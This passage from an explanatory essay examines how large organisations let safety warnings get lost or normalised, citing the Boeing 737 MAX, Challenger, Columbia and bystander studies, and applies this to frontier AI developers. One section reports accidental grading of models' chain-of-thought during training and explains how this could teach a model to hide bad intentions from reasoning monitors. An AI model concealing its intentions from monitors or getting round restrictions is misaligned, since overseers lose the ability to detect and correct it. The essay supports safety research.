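Smaller developers are not necessarily safer. A company of 20 people could easily pass on news about the filter, but it might never have tested long conversations, and it probably couldn't employ a virologist.

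The National Academies' 2015 report, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science*, noted that large scientific groups, like frontier developers, are often multiteam systems. According to the National Academies' 2025 review, such systems have more resources, more flexibility and more specialised teams. They are also very hard to coordinate, and their teams may pursue conflicting goals. The 2015 report recommended that groups spread over several places develop a common vocabulary. It also suggested giving each place semi-independent work, to reduce the burden of constant electronic communication. The second recommendation works against the first, because semi-independent teams have less occasion to use the common vocabulary.

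Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) measured the gains and losses together in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*. They assigned 258 people recruited online to 47 teams of one to 32. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage the tweets described. Participants' pay depended on how long they were active and how well their team did.

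People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent less time classifying damage, which takes thought, and more time discarding irrelevant messages. But they worked together more, and the larger teams made better maps. To test whether cooperation itself had helped, Mao and colleagues combined the maps of people who had worked alone, as if they had been a team. On a scale where 1 is perfect, real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535 and the artificial teams averaged 0.348.

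That score gives equal weight to finding real damage and avoiding false reports. The artificial teams consistently found a larger share of the real damage but scored lower because their maps also contained so many false reports. This matters for safety because missing a hazard usually does more harm than checking a false alarm. A developer might do better to have several people search before they hear each other's views, and then have someone sort through the results. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only four teams of 16 and four of 32. Everyone also saw the same messages, so the experiment didn't test how well large teams combine facts that different members hold.

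Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) worked on a much larger scale in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and gave each a score for how far it "disrupted" earlier work. For a paper, the score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite it without citing its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its sources. A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Small teams scored higher, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. As teams grew from one person to 50, the typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles.

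This result measures novelty, not safety, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that large teams overlook things. A large team that extends a known testing method may score badly on disruption and still prevent an accident. At most, the study suggests that large teams pay less attention to unfashionable ideas, which may include unfamiliar hazards.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the well-documented case of the Boeing 737 MAX, a team changed something while other people kept relying on the old description of it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

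Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The software compensated by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The original version did this only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

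In early 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to deal with it and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also removed the g-force condition, because the low-speed problem arose without high g-forces. After that, one faulty angle sensor alone could trigger MCAS, and if the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again seconds later.

News of the redesign reached some groups at Boeing and at its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but not others.

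| Group | What it knew after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers who redesigned MCAS | The new version |
| Boeing technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA over training | The old version, until November 2016 |
| FAA flight-test staff | The new version |
| Key FAA certification engineers | The old version |
| FAA staff who approved pilot training | The old version |

The FAA rows come from the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Some people at the agency knew about the change, but those who most needed to know did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had similarly found in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the certification documents, and that information about it had gone to "disconnected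 groups". The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined the software more closely if its technical staff had known the details.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to check how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The tests reproduced the movement but not the broken sensor behind it, which in a real flight would also set off several other warnings. Boeing therefore assumed that pilots would react correctly without having seen them deal with the movement and the warnings together.

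Divided knowledge explains only part of the disaster, because people who had relevant information failed to pass it on. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing never told the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS after learning of the redesign. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

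The earlier part of the story applies best to AI. A developer may change its graders, filters and test environments far more often than Boeing changed MCAS, and each change can make another team's safety assessment wrong without anyone noticing. The teams that use a component need to be told how it now works, and someone also has to find the assessments that relied on the previous version and redo them.

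### Harm as another team's problem

Division of labour also affects what people think they should look for. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Almost all acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they generally thought preventing that harm was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

At each stage of development, people could point to someone better placed to worry about harm. Those who made general-purpose tools thought the danger lay with the people who applied them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes had become gun barrels. An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to deal with bias, and held the client who deployed the system responsible. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was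 glad that programme managers kept him away from the users.

Some developers lacked the knowledge to recognise a problem. A student building software to detect cancer had never seen the X-ray machine that produced his images, so he couldn't judge how its settings might distort them. One woman noticed a problem because she had watched the videos a client supplied for a project it called "object tracking". They showed garment workers on 15-hour shifts, and she realised the system would report them for taking breaks. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the project who had looked at the data. Her team gave the work low priority until the client lost interest.

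Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that modular work breaks up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. People who can't see how their work might cause harm have little reason to think it is their duty to look for it, and without that duty they have little reason to look.

The study reports how people describe their responsibilities and doesn't count the hazards they missed. It also deliberately covers AI work outside the few companies that build and deploy everything themselves, so many of the participants were separated from their users by contracts as well as by team boundaries. Staff at a frontier developer can in principle ask their colleagues directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may be unaware of risks that its suppliers built in. The suppliers may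 withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from how several suppliers' products interact. Doing everything in one company removes much of the first obstacle but doesn't remove the other two.

Widder suggests either clarifying who is responsible for which ethical tasks or strengthening the connections between modules so that people with partial knowledge meet. He also raises the possibility of building AI without modular supply chains. For a frontier developer, strengthening connections looks the most useful against hazards like the long conversations, because the developer can't assign a task before someone has thought of it.

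### Grading the reasoning by accident

Two frontier developers have reported a mistake of this general kind in their own training. Current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that reading this reasoning has proved an effective way to catch misbehaviour, but warns that some kinds of training could make it less reliable. If a model is rewarded for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the reasoning and still act on them. OpenAI had therefore advised against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning of frontier models, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

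In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded models partly on their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, other AI models read a record of what the model did and score it. For several released models, some graders could also see the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed a draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

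No one caught the error while those models were in training. OpenAI found it after building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. It then checked for damage and found that seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour had stayed fairly steady. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure.

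The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that these checks removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still worried about rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand, and was penalized only then, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal without affecting the average scores. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed signs of this sort.

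Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale. It disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

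Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least Anthropic's second such incident. A separate error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of training for Opus 4.6. The even earlier Claude Opus 4 had also been affected, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid the practice.

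The same article offers a guess about the cause, which it calls wild speculation. Many groups may have been building training environments in parallel, and any group could have made the mistake, but nobody was directly responsible for making sure none did. If so, the engineers could see what their scoring code was reading but had no particular reason to think it mattered, while the people who relied on the reasoning for oversight, and knew it mattered, had no reason to read the code. The guess fits the facts, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

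The article estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring code received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance would be about 78%. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, it would be less than 1%, so a company would need an automatic check to find an error that rare.

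But the inspector would also have to know that the reasoning should not be there. To anyone else, an affected example would look like an ordinary record of a model at work.

Assigning people to the problem may not be enough either. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake and reported hearing that some people there were working hard to prevent it. Those people cared about the hazard and knew what it would look like, but OpenAI later disclosed that some graders had been reading the reasoning anyway. Finding those graders took a program that could search all the training runs.

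## How known warnings come to look acceptable

At OpenAI and Anthropic, some graders read the models' reasoning because nobody had noticed the error. Often, though, people find a problem, measure it, discuss it in formal meetings and continue the work anyway. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol knew for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The flights continued until January 1986, when a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

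### Structural secrecy and the normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying the *Challenger* decision and explained it partly by structural secrecy. In *System Effects*, she argues that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even when everyone knows it exists, because it makes the people responsible for oversight depend on others for information. She also described the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed.

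Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy both differ from concealment and from knowingly gambling with safety. Suppose a rule forbids a fuel valve to leak, and an engineer measures a leak of one drop a minute. An engineer who deletes the reading is concealing the problem. A manager who believes the tank may explode, and launches anyway to win a bonus, is gambling. But if the team tests the valve, decides that one drop is harmless, and a month later judges two drops by comparing them with one, it is normalizing the leak. Structural secrecy occurs if the team then truthfully tells its director that the leak is "within limits", and the director never learns that the limit used to be zero.

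In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts choosing the *Challenger* disaster as an example of misconduct because the official inquiry had described managers breaking safety rules under pressure to launch. Thirteen months into the research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

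Vaughan (1998) points out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the law relies heavily on punishment to control organisations, and that this assumes people weigh the consequences before they act. A penalty for knowingly launching an unsafe rocket does little to deter managers who think the rocket is safe, although it may encourage them to check.

### Four years of damaged seals

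Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments, so that the second could hold if the first failed. The nozzle had similar seals, and putty shielded them all from the heat. Nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced how that expectation changed.

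| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol saw no significant problem; a NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a first seal | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
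| 1982 | Tests showed that the second seal might not work as a backup | NASA classified the joint as having no backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Two first seals burned on one flight | NASA accepted that some seals would burn on future flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first seal in four joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
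| April 1985 | At a nozzle joint, the first seal lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second also burned | NASA restricted further launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row |

By 1984 the engineers were asking how much burning the seals could survive, as well as why they burned. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a seal, and a seal missing 0.095 inches had held in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. The next year a seal in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The calculation depended on the first seal closing the gap, and this one never did. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, raised the problem with NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy: if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, there was little reason to trust it for the joints between segments.

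Mulloy replied that the leak test before that flight had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and that NASA had since raised the pressure. But higher pressure also caused more damage. The test forced air into the joint, which blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through those holes at ignition. The nozzle joint was damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the seals worked.

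Vaughan describes three ways in which such warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others seemed weak because the circumstances looked unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, noted that the January 1985 launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. The rest became routine, because eight of the nine flights in 1985 had damaged or overheated seals and one more burnt seal looked normal for the booster.

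The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weak evidence of safety. If each launch had carried a 4% chance of destruction, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

In December 1985, NASA wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, though he belonged to a team that was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger* launched. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request to close it and that the entry was a mistake. Either way, the restriction on launches never came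 up in the readiness reviews for the flight.

### How a caveat gets lost on the way up

After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol warned NASA that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the seals. The warning was still in an 18-page briefing at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA. Nine days later, at the top-level review, a single chart with no mention of temperature had replaced the 18 pages. The chart gave "redundancy" as one reason the risk was acceptable, although NASA had formally decided two years earlier that the joint had no dependable backup.

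A caveat can disappear without anyone intending it. Suppose it has to get through five levels of management, each with an 80% chance of passing it on. Its chance of reaching the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For a 90% chance, each level would have to pass it on about 98% of the time. This calculation is based on the levels being independent, but managers who share a deadline may all drop the same awkward caveat. A separate second route with the same odds would raise the caveat's chance of reaching the top to about 55%.

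Larger companies usually have more levels of management, but the number of levels grows slowly. If every manager has eight direct reports, a caveat from the most junior staff needs three handovers to reach the chief executive of a company of 585 people, and four in a company of 4,681. If the caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each handover, its chance of reaching the chief executive is 51% in the smaller company and 41% in the larger one. Careless summaries that lowered the 80% to 74% would also reduce the smaller company's figure to about 41%, so they can do as much harm as an eightfold increase in staff.

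### Who had to prove what

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with seals colder than 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol had tested this by squeezing an O-ring and then moving the metal away. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained it after ten minutes. In a real booster, the second seal's chance of working began to fall within a fifth of a second of ignition.

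The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's telephone conference from testimony. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching until the seals were at least 53°F. Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two of their engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A more senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

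Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. The change mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Suppose the data are compatible with any chance of failure between 1% and 30%. With those data, the launch waits if engineers must prove it safe and goes ahead if they must prove it unsafe. Feynman pointed out that even a correct warning could not have fully met the new standard, since five of the joints on *Challenger* held.

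Including the undamaged flights would have helped the managers. They compared only flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern with temperature among them. The commission looked at all 24 flights. It found heat damage to the seals on all four launches at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%.

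The people who made the final decision heard none of this. Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the seals, because he thought it had been settled at his level. Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

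The commission blamed Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves, and concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to please a major customer. Vaughan puts less weight on individuals, writing that everyone at NASA knew about the burnt seals and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The commission's evidence partly supports her, since NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the damage in August 1985. But the evidence also shows that Aldrich and his superior did not know about the launch restriction, and the chief astronaut spoke of a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had heard of. The normalization of deviance explains the years of acceptance well, but is less convincing as an explanation of the half-hour at Thiokol when managers overruled their own engineers after a customer objected.

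### *Columbia*, seventeen years later

NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On re-entry sixteen days later, hot gas got in through the damage and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven people on board.

That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the launches for which it had pictures, although the original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. Over the years, engineers had come to see foam damage as something to repair between flights. A few days after the disaster, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit the wing and said, "We were comfortable with it."

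Engineers who watched film of the strike couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing. The board counted three requests for the Department of Defense to photograph the shuttle in orbit. One came from the team analysing the strike, which sent it through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Managers took the choice of route as a sign that the pictures were desirable but not essential. The chair of the mission management team asked who had a formal requirement for them, found nobody, and ended the effort without speaking to the analysis team. The engineers were left having to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures they needed to do so.

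Their doubts also became less visible as others summarised the analysis. According to the heading of one slide, test data showed that the method for predicting damage was conservative. The last line gave the volume of the foam as about 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as three, so the team was relying on tests with pieces about 640 times smaller. A manager then gave the mission management team a short spoken summary that left out most of this uncertainty.

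The board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the *Challenger* disaster. For example, NASA had created a new safety office after 1986, but the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. The striking resemblance between the two disasters does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*.

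### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier developers are repeating this history. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Before *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, people came to accept warnings because of four mechanisms, which were production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.
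2. These mechanisms arise whenever organisations manage risk under competition, whatever the technology.
3. AI companies show all four.
4. The mechanisms work through safety procedures, so a company can complete every procedure and still drift.
5. AI companies are therefore predisposed to drift towards a serious failure.

The official inquiries support the first premise well, although each disaster illustrates some of the mechanisms much better than others. For the second, Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found such drift in all five industries. Direct evidence for the fourth premise comes from NASA, whose readiness reviews approved flight after flight with burnt seals, but the premise applies to AI only by analogy. The third premise needs the closest look because the direct evidence covers only part of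 each claim.

| Mechanism | Direct evidence about AI companies | Part that rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A few companies compete to release the best model, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who urge caution now have to prove a model unsafe |
| False assurance | Companies use test scores as evidence of safety, and some models have done well on tests that missed worrying behaviour | Each release without a disaster lowers the standard for the next |
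| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that their companies put products first | Division of labour keeps warnings from the people who decide |
| Erosion of oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Outside oversight has weakened through familiarity, as it did at Boeing |

Barkett and colleagues support the claim about proof mostly with theoretical work on AI races, not records of release meetings. The resignations show that some researchers disagreed with their managers, but not that there was structural secrecy, since a researcher who argues with senior managers and loses has at least reached them. Outside oversight of AI can't have eroded much if it was never strong. A lack of oversight is still dangerous, but the remedy is to build it rather than to restore lost independence, as was needed with Boeing's regulator.

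Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", and that the resignations and changes to safety frameworks could equally come from organisations that are learning. They also accept that AI companies discuss such risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to collect every version of each company's safety framework and compare the dates of changes with the dates of safety findings and rivals' releases. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become stricter or better qualified. If they are drifting, the rules should loosen after rivals' releases.

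NASA's record suggests that this test will be harder to apply than it sounds. Mulloy testified that new hot-gas tests had shown a seal could survive losing 0.125 inches, up from 0.095. The looser limit looks like learning because it followed real data, but the tests measured how much burning a seal could survive, and the original design allowed none. Anyone studying the frameworks would need to check whether a new finding answers the original safety question or an easier one.

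### Lessons that computing has not learned

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider range of disasters to list six lessons they think the AI industry has yet to learn. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame the operator when it fails.

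Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organization discouraging bad news. The bank's risk staff ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and customers withdrew their money until it collapsed. An AI company could do the same by rewriting a safety test that its model had failed. Sometimes a test is faulty, so rewriting it is suspicious mainly when nobody would have questioned the test if the model had passed.

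Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of simple remedies. A company may appoint an official critic, but experiments on team discussions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. Sincere critics of the *Challenger* launch also failed to stop it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protected channels and real power to change decisions.

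They think more highly of a practice that software companies already use to keep services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, an amount engineers call an error budget. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the team delays new features. Senior managers can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult, and they have to account for it afterwards.

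An error budget makes drift harder because a team sets the limit before anyone knows which launch it will delay. NASA, by contrast, worked out its limit for burnt seals after the seals had started to burn. Error budgets work well for outages, which are frequent, easy to count and bad for business. They are less suited to rare disasters, because a company could go years without using any of its budget and learn nothing about the danger. A developer could instead count precursors, such as a model's attempts to get round its restrictions, provided it defined beforehand what counts as one.

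The two papers support each other less than their shared conclusions suggest, because both rely on Vaughan's work on *Challenger* and neither measures how common these failings are at AI companies. They also disagree about AI. Barkett and colleagues think it makes drift more likely because its faults are hard to inspect, while Kroll and colleagues regard it as much like other complex technology and reject the focus on hypothetical future systems.

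### What disasters cannot show

Investigators study organisations that have had disasters, so they can't tell how often drift leads to one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 risky projects, 400 come to accept some departure from their safety rules. Ten of those 400 end in disaster, and none of the other 600 do. Every inquiry would find drift, yet 97.5% of the drifting projects would have finished without a disaster. NASA's managers made a similar error when they left the undamaged flights out of their comparison. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

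NASA also sometimes resisted drift. Vaughan notes that the agency always halted flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The organisation and the schedule were the same in these cases, but the danger was easier to see. This is some reason to expect more drift in AI development, where people often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous.

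Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the one memo that was right and forget the many warnings that came to nothing. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and the official who waived the backup rule in 1983 recalled that the boosters had been among the programme's smallest worries. Vaughan stresses that the warnings looked much less clear at the time. But at least one warning was explicit before the disaster. In July 1985, Boisjoly told Thiokol's managers in a memo that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life", and asked for a team to work on the problem immediately.

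It is also unclear what AI companies could be deviating from, because much of AI safety has no settled standard, whereas the shuttle had written design requirements. But an AI company can depart from its own published commitments, which are specific enough to check. OpenAI had advised against training that puts pressure on a model's reasoning, so it broke a norm when it accidentally graded that reasoning. This was not normalized deviance, because nobody had examined the practice and judged it acceptable. It would become so if developers began to accept later cases because earlier ones had done no visible harm.

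Pressure to deliver may matter more than the size of the organisation. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, about ten engineers and four managers took part in Thiokol's private discussion. The managers heard the objections directly, so pressure from a customer explains why they changed their advice better than size or filtering does. But Aldrich, at NASA, never heard the objections, in large part because of the levels of management between him and the engineers. A small AI company in a hurry could therefore repeat Thiokol's mistake, and a large one could also fail to pass objections up to its senior managers.

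### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need records of ordinary projects as well as failed ones to learn how often drift ends badly. An AI company could record every departure from its safety framework that it accepts, including the original limit, the reason for accepting the departure, and what happened afterwards. After several dozen releases, these records would show how many departures were harmless and whether the limits kept moving in the same direction.

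The effect of hindsight is easier to test. Researchers could mix internal safety reports written before a serious incident with reports from releases that went well, then ask engineers who did not know the outcomes to pick out the ones that preceded the incident. If the engineers did no better than chance, the warnings were not clear at the time, but if they did well, the people who approved the release had less excuse.

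Separating the effects of team size and deadline pressure requires releases that differ in only one of them. A company could compare models it launched against a fixed date with models it launched when they were ready, and trace each evaluator's caveats from the first report to the summary that decision-makers read. If many caveats were lost at every level of reporting, even without a deadline, that would point to team size. If the caveats arrived intact but decision-makers overrode them more often near a deadline, pressure would be the better explanation. The minutes would also need to record whether decision-makers asked for proof that the model was safe or proof that it was dangerous.

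## Why people who know of a problem stay silent

The *Challenger* engineers argued against the launch, but many people who know of a danger never speak up. Workplace researchers use the term "voice" for raising a problem or an idea with someone who could act on it. Employees often withhold it even when they are sure of their facts.

An engineer at a frontier developer might notice that the monitoring in a test environment has been off for a week. Forty people use the environment and can see this too. She may say nothing because she assumes one of the other 39 has reported it. She may fear her manager, who turned the monitoring off to save time. Or she may expect nothing to happen, because the company ignored her last two reports. Her silence looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Protecting her from retaliation won't help if she thinks a colleague has already reported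 the problem, and making reporting part of her job won't help much if nobody reads her reports.

### Expecting someone else to act

The first reason is that each person feels less duty to act when others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They began to study it after a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later research found that the newspaper reports were badly exaggerated, but the reports led to a very good experiment.

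In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put each student alone in a small room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. After about two minutes the system cut him off. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants couldn't find out what the others were doing. Darley and Latané measured how long each participant took to leave the room and report the seizure.

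| Other listeners, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported before the cut-off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, everyone who believed they were the only person listening to a man having a seizure eventually reported it, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening ever did. Many of the people who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to respond when the experiment ended.

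The man having the seizure, however, needed help from only one person. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and act independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. But the larger group was slower. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was still zero.

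Fischer and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis covering more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers. Colleagues at a frontier developer usually know each other, which should make them more likely to act, but an odd line in a log rarely looks like a dangerous emergency.

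Outside the laboratory, someone usually steps in. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the seizure experiment, because each person in a larger group can be less likely to help even though it is more likely that someone will. People in the street could also see whether anyone had stepped in yet, whereas an engineer reading a log usually can't tell whether a colleague has already written to the security team.

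Seeing others ignore a problem can also make people less likely to report it. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors sat with them and ignored the smoke. The actors' calm suggested that nothing was wrong. A message thread could have the same effect if twenty engineers have read about a strange result and none has replied.

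### Open secrets at work

Responding to a stranger's seizure over an intercom is very different from telling a manager about a flaw in a product. The closest evidence about companies comes from *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that when more employees have the same information, each feels less personally responsible for telling a manager.

They tested this in three ways. First, they surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company and found that employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their colleagues also knew about. This result has other possible explanations. For example, a problem that everyone knows about may be less serious, or a manager may have already heard about it.

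In two experiments, people were less likely to speak up about a problem when they thought others also knew of it. One put 163 undergraduates in a laboratory version of a workplace hierarchy, and the other asked 440 working adults in the United States how they would act in an imagined situation. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the university's summary of the research, reports that the result held in both experiments and a third study after statistical controls for whether participants felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This helps to rule out fear and futility as explanations. Two employees who feel equally safe and equally hopeful may therefore still behave differently if one thinks only she knows of the problem and the other thinks everyone does.

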